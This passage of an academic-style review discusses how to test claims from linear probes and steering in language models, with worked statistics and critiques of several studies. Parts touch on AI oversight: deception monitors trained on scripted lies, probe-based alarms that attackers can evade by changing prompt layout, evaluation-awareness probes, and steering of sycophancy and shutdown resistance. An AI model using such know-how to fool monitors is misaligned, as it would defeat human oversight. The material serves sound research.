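3. The probe beats both the averaged layer-zero embeddings and a text-only classifier, and the interval for each difference lies above zero. This excludes vocabulary and simple wording.
4. The probe still works where the suspected surface cue is absent or points the wrong way. This excludes cues that the baselines were too simple to use, such as the order in which a prompt presents its parts.
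5. Any claim about angles, distances or variance beats a null matched to the geometry of the activations, which excludes anisotropy.
6. Changing the representation changes the model's behaviour in the predicted way, and by more than comparable changes without the claimed meaning. This excludes information that the model carries but never uses, and also the damage that any disturbance would do.
7. On some inputs the state departs from the facts, and the model behaves as if the state were correct. If this never happens, the probe may be reading a property of the input and not what the model makes of it.

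A researcher needs only a fair test on new sources to claim that a label is decodable. Claiming that the model represents the label also requires the baselines and the data that separate the label from the surface of the input. Words like "belief", "emotion" and "awareness" suggest that the state has an effect inside the model, so a claim that uses them also needs an intervention.

The interval in the third standard should come from paired results, since the probe and the baseline classify the same examples. Let $b$ be the number of test examples that only the probe gets right, $c$ the number that only the baseline gets right, and $n$ the total. Then

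$$\text{difference}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{standard error}\approx\frac1n\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that, out of 400 examples, the probe alone is correct on $b=24$ and the baseline alone is correct on $c=4$. The probe then leads by 5 points, with a 95% interval from about 2.5 to 7.5. If the accuracies are 90% and 85%, treating them as independent widens the interval to between 0.4 and 9.6. If the probe trails the baseline, the conditional probing of Hewitt and colleagues is the fairer test.

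### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three widely accepted criteria for representation from philosophy and asks how to test them in language models. The criteria are that a pattern of activations carries information about a property, that the system uses that information to perform its task, and that the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

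One of Harding's examples shows why error matters. Suppose BERT is used to judge grammar and rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation only makes sense if an activation can misrepresent a word. In Harding's terms, an activation does so if it leads later layers to process the input as though it had a property that it lacks.

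*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops this criterion from its list for diagnosing representations, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure. Whether information leaves room for error depends on how information is defined. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that on the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. Mutual information, which probes estimate, requires only a statistical relationship. Even if misrepresentation isn't part of the definition of representation, it is a useful test because it separates the model's state from the facts that the state is about.

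Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask the narrower question of when an internal representation is enough like a belief to be called one. They propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as criteria, all of which are matters of degree. Roughly, the representation should be accurate about things the model can be expected to have learned, be consistent with logical relations such as negation, work the same way across subjects, and guide what the model writes.

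| Criterion | What a probe can contribute |
|---|---|
| Information | Evidence that the label is readable, and how easily |
| Misrepresentation | Readings to compare with the facts and with the model's behaviour |
| Accuracy | The score on held-out statements |
| Coherence | Readings for a statement and its negation, which should add up to about 1 |
| Uniformity | Scores on subjects absent from training |
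| Use | Nothing without an intervention |

Given the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, anything in the prompt meets the information criterion almost automatically. The coherence criterion is harder to meet. Garg's truth probe on a 70B model, when trained without negated statements, scored below chance on them, so whatever it read didn't behave like a belief under negation.

A probe that is better at detecting truth can also be worse at detecting what the model believes. Suppose a model has false beliefs about 100 of 1,000 statements. A probe that read its beliefs perfectly would get those 100 wrong and score 90%. A probe that scores 97% must disagree with the model on at least 70 statements. A researcher can look for this problem by checking whether the probe and the model make the same mistakes. If each gets 100 statements wrong and their errors are unrelated, they should share only about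 10 errors. But this check assumes that the model's answers reflect its beliefs, and researchers studying deception don't trust those answers.

### Erasing a property

One way to test use is to remove the information and see whether the model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2021). They trained a linear probe on BERT for a property such as part of speech and removed the probe's direction $w$, scaled to length 1, from every activation:

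$$h'=h-(w\cdot h)\,w$$

They then trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe could predict the property. Removing part-of-speech information damaged BERT's word predictions far more than removing the same number of random directions. Removing information about phrase boundaries made little difference, although probes could predict them accurately. Probe accuracy was therefore a poor guide to which information BERT used.

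Kumar, Tan and Sharma objected in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) that a probe also uses features that merely correlate with the property, so the procedure removes those too. For example, suppose one coordinate of the activation encodes a state $y$ and another encodes a surface feature $z$, both of them +1 or −1, with a correlation of 0.9. After the researcher removes the coordinate for $y$, the one for $z$ still predicts $y$ with 95% accuracy, so the procedure removes it as well. If the model had used only $z$, its behaviour would change, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that it used $y$. A control that removes random directions doesn't reveal the mistake, because those directions mostly have little overlap with either coordinate.

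Unchanged behaviour after erasure doesn't show that the model ignores a property, because later layers may read the property in a nonlinear form that remains even when erasure removes every linear trace. For correlated features, the remedy is again data in which $y$ and $z$ vary independently.

### Bias directions that did no better than chance

A researcher who uses steering doesn't have to remove every trace of the property, but she still has to show that the chosen direction has an effect that other directions don't have.

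Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, looked for directions that encode cognitive biases in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They covered four families, including errors of judgement such as anchoring and a preference for whichever option comes first. In their first experiment, a probe distinguished prompts that trigger a bias from prompts with an added instruction to think objectively. It scored over 99% even at layer 0, and they concluded that it had detected the instruction. (Their layer 0 is probably the output of the first block, because they number the 80 blocks from 0 to 79.)

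A second design removed the presence of guidance as a cue by including guidance of similar form in both prompts. One version recommended a mental shortcut and the other warned against it. The probes still averaged 97.8%, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that the models encode biases. But the labels record which version the prompt contained, not whether the model's answer was biased, and the two versions use different words, such as "reliable indicators" and "do not reliably predict". A word-count classifier would probably do about as well.

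The steering results are weaker still. Huang and colleagues compared the learned directions with 100 random directions of the same length. Their effects were statistically indistinguishable in all eight combinations of model and family (p-values from 0.19 to 0.94). On average, the learned directions lowered the share of biased answers by 12.0 points and the random ones by 11.3. The random directions did better in three cases, so the paper's statement that learned directions "consistently outperform controls" doesn't hold. A direction learned from one family also worked about as well on the others. With 50 test prompts per family, the experiment could have missed a small specific effect, but it gives no good evidence of one.

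Random directions may have reduced bias by damaging the models. The comparison used a steering strength of 1.5, and in an earlier sweep, strengths of 1.0 and above left the models unable to answer any of ten questions as easy as naming the capital of France. A model this impaired may also stop giving answers that count as biased. The paper reports that steering cuts bias by 26 to 32% while Llama keeps its abilities, but the two findings come from different settings. Llama kept its abilities at a strength of 0.1, where bias fell by only 5 to 9%, and the larger reductions needed strengths of 1.6 to 3.0.

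### Directions that beat their controls

*How Far Can You Steer?* reports the opposite outcome for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and resistance to shutdown, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each direction is the average difference between activations for paired answers. Each test item offers two answers, and the gain is the change in the probability of the intended answer. The study chose layers and strengths using one part of the data, froze them, and measured the gain on another part. Over 109 frozen settings, the gain averaged 0.124, with a 95% interval from 0.105 to 0.144.

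The study drew 20 null directions of each kind for every setting. Pooling its results over the four models gives the following comparison.

| Null directions | Average gain | Settings in which the learned direction exceeds the null's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random, same length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Same pairs, shuffled labels | 0.001 | 72% |
| Random, same disruption of unrelated text | 0.003 | 84% |

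The averages near zero are weak evidence, because the effects of opposite directions roughly cancel, as the scores did in the AUROC check by Heidari and colleagues. The last column is better evidence because, with 20 draws, an ordinary direction would exceed the 97.5th percentile in only 5 to 10% of settings. Shuffled labels are the hardest null to beat, perhaps because some of the directions they produce closely resemble the learned one, as Luo and colleagues found in their own experiment.

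The choice of measure may explain much of the contrast with *CogBias*. Almost any kind of damage can lower the share of biased answers, but damage has no built-in tendency to favour one of two fixed answers. *How Far Can You Steer?* also steered each behaviour both up and down, and an effect that reverses with the sign of the vector is hard to attribute to general damage.

The gains don't always carry over to open-ended replies. When a language model scored these replies from 0 to 4, sycophancy was 1.35 under negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 under positive steering. Hallucination rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 under both negative and positive steering. The direction affected choices between two answers, but it evidently didn't control how much the models made up.

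### Following the letter instead of the meaning

A direction can outperform random ones and still control the wrong thing. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built steering directions from questions in which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected" behaviour. They then reassigned the letters without changing the directions. A direction that encodes the meaning "expected" should now favour whichever letter has that meaning, while one that encodes the letter C should still favour C.

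With the original letters, steering moved the models' preference towards the target answer by 4.63 on a logarithmic scale, after subtracting the effect of random directions. When the letters were reassigned so that A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", the preference for the target meaning changed by −0.33, while the preference for the target's old letter rose by 3.00. These figures are averages over four models and three pairs of labels. A component with 15.4% of each steering direction's squared length accounted for 96.3% of the letter effect.

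The pattern isn't universal. On a second dataset, of social judgements, the directions followed the meaning, and one model's directions also did so on a test of logical relations between sentences. But the directions that followed the letter and those that followed the meaning would all have passed a comparison with random directions. Only a change that put the letter and the meaning in conflict distinguished the two kinds, much as Devbunova's crossed prompts did for probes.

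### A null for the variable itself

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh turns this concern into a general standard: a positive result counts only to the extent that it exceeds a control run through the same procedure without the identity of the variable under test. In his experiments, an expert's recommendation of a wrong option increased how often three models chose it by 64 to 68 percentage points. Yet in three of the four models he tested, the written explanations credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases. The explanations might still draw on the recommendation without mentioning it, and he pairs each kind of evidence for this with its own control.

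| Evidence | Alternative explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect | These components matter for any text | Components of the same kind, layer and general importance |
| Copying activations from the answer into the explanation changes the explanation | Any foreign activation would change it | Activations from a run with a different recommendation |
| A direction predicts the recommendation | The information is present but idle | Editing along a direction fitted to shuffled labels, or one matched to the covariance |

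The copying test shows how much of an apparent effect a control can explain. Activations from the run with the original recommendation moved the output by 0.194, and activations from a run with a different recommendation moved it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of the information they carried about the expert.

For directions, Eftekharizadeh fixed a rule before opening the test data. Let θ be the effect of editing along the tested direction and $\theta_0$ the effect of the null, on a scale where 1 is the effect of really changing the recommendation. The result passes if the 95% interval for θ excludes zero, the interval for $\theta_0$ lies within ±0.10, and the upper limit of

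$$R=\frac{|\theta_0|}{|\theta|}$$

is below 0.5. The last condition means that a direction without the right labels may reproduce less than half of the effect. The figure of one half is a convention, but fixing it in advance prevents a researcher from moving it to save a result.

The strongest direction in the three main models predicted the recommendation with an R² of 0.95 and clearly beat a covariance-matched direction. It still failed, because a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of its effect. In Qwen3-1.7B, the recommendation was readable with an R² of 0.94, but erasing it had an effect of 0.0000, with an interval from −0.0029 to 0.0030. One further model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed for one type of intervention, though the tested direction and the null changed the activations by unequal amounts.

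A failed control shows only that the claim is not established. The model may still use the recommendation through a nonlinear code or at another position. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the recommendation was easiest to read. In two of the models this was layer 2 or 3, where the option letter may still have been close to its literal form. The scrambled direction comes from the same activation differences as the real one, so it may keep some information about the recommendation, which would make the test too strict.

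### Good probes and good grammar

If probe accuracy measured how well a model uses a property, models with higher probe accuracy should do better at tasks that depend on that property. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues tested this for syntax in 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters (*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, 2025). They used three kinds of probe to reconstruct a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. Before probing, they subtracted each word's layer-zero embedding from its deeper activations to reduce the influence of word meaning. This leaves everything the blocks added, which can include information copied from other words.

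The study measured grammatical behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar. A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. In one pair, "the guests who conceal every waiter" should continue with "donate", not "donates", although "waiter" is the nearer noun.

None of the three probes significantly predicted a model's overall accuracy on BLiMP. Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only the agreement of words like "himself" with the noun they refer to showed a significant relationship between probe results and accuracy. For that phenomenon, a control probe that had learned only context-free similarity between words predicted accuracy about as well. Models with generally better activations may do better on both probing and BLiMP. Agarwal and colleagues also checked individual sentences from difficult constructions. They compared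 whether the probe found the link that mattered, such as the one between subject and verb, with whether the model passed the BLiMP sentence pair, and the two results agreed in only 40 to 60% of cases.

The models usually prefer the grammatical sentence, so this result doesn't show that they lack syntax. They may encode it in a form other than the trees that linguists draw. The comparison could also have missed a moderate relationship. With 32 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant, and about 0.50 to meet the strictest threshold after correction for 13 phenomena. The models' overall accuracies also fall in a narrow range, roughly 0.78 to 0.86. Still, a model's choices between sentences are a better measure of how well it handles grammar than a probe is.

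### Can the surface predict a real state?

Some states may be fully predictable from surface features. Imagine a night porter who believes a guest is asleep whenever the guest's light is off. A light meter would predict his belief perfectly, but he still has the belief. Someone defending a probing claim can argue that a model could likewise infer frustration from the word "useless" or a test from four lettered options, and that this is good inference if the cue is reliable.

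The sceptic can accept all this and reply that the light meter's success is no evidence of a belief. Evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the porter walking quietly past the door. It is stronger if he also walks quietly past the dark room of a guest who is awake, because he is then acting on a belief that is false.

The same kind of evidence could help settle whether Devbunova's standard probe detects only the benchmark format or also a state of the model. A researcher could look for behaviour that other kinds of test also produce, such as extra caution in free-text test scenarios. If users' requests in benchmark format produced the same caution, and an intervention on the probe's direction removed it in both formats, the model would plausibly have a state that the format triggers. Without such results, calling the direction "evaluation awareness" explains no more than calling it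 "lettered options".

### Probes that only have to detect

Engineers who use probes as alarms may find most of these standards irrelevant. If a probe catches malicious prompts reliably and with little compute, it may not matter whether it responds to malice or to an odd use of line breaks. Herrmann and Levinstein make a related concession that, in some contexts, trusting an AI system doesn't require examining its internals if other safeguards hold, such as reliable estimates of uncertainty.

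A probe used as an alarm doesn't need to pass the tests of use and misrepresentation, but it must be reliable on the inputs it will receive. Fomin's probes did much worse on datasets they hadn't trained on, and surface cues may be part of the reason. An attacker can also change a prompt's layout more easily than its purpose. Tests with held-out sources and reversed cues therefore measure how well an alarm performs. The text-only baseline matters too, because a word-count classifier that does equally well takes less compute to run and is easier to inspect.

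Evaluating a probe as a detector also requires figures that a claim about internal states doesn't need. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is malicious, and a probe catches 99% of the malicious prompts while flagging 1% of the harmless ones. Among 100,000 prompts, it raises 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only 9% of its alarms are correct. AUROC doesn't show this, because it doesn't depend on how rare malicious prompts are.

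Even a probe used only as a detector needs evidence about what it reads if people rely on it for cases that nobody can test in advance. For example, a deception monitor trained and tested only on scripted lies may have to catch a model's first unscripted one. Its past performance is weak evidence that it will, so people who expect it to work are assuming that it reads something common to all deception.

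### Grading an invented claim

Suppose a paper claims that an 8-billion-parameter model "registers when a user is in a hurry and adapts its replies". The evidence is a linear probe trained on 2,000 messages to a software help desk, which staff had labelled as hurried or not. The probe reads the final prompt token at layer 20 and has an AUROC of 0.95 on held-out messages. The figures are invented.

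| Standard | What the author did | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Declared in advance | Fixed the contrast and baselines, but picked the best of 33 layers on the held-out help-desk messages | Partly met |
| 2. New sources | Tested the frozen probe on messages to a travel agency, where it scored 0.86 | Met |
| 3. Baselines | On the travel messages, averaged embeddings scored 0.74 and a text classifier 0.79. The intervals for both differences lie above zero | Met |
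| 4. Surface pulled apart | Wrote calm messages with the word "urgent" and hurried ones without it. The probe scored 0.71, the text classifier 0.22 | Met for keywords |
| 5. Matched null | Reported a cosine of 0.30 with a "stress" direction and compared it only with isotropic random directions | Not met |
| 6. Intervention | Steering shortened replies by 18%, but 8 of 99 directions from shuffled labels shortened them at least as much | Not met |
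| 7. Misrepresentation | No test | Not met |

Choosing the layer using the help-desk messages inflates the 0.95 a little but not the 0.86, which comes from new data. The 0.71 is the most informative score, because a classifier that relied on the obvious words scored far below chance on the same messages. It is also much lower than 0.95, so keywords probably contributed to the original result. Other cues, such as short sentences, may still explain part of the 0.71.

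The paper should drop the cosine of 0.30 unless a matched null supports it. The steering result has a p-value of (1 + 8)/100, or 0.09, and general damage to the model could also shorten its replies. The paper can therefore say that the model's activations contain readable information about urgency beyond keywords, but it hasn't shown that the model "adapts its replies".

To support that part, the author could collect terse messages from calm people and select those the probe misclassifies as hurried. If the model answers these more briefly than equally terse messages that the probe classifies correctly, its behaviour follows the probe's classification rather than the user's actual situation. She could then subtract the direction and check whether the replies return to normal length. As a null, she could subtract directions for unrelated contrasts, such as formal versus casual messages.
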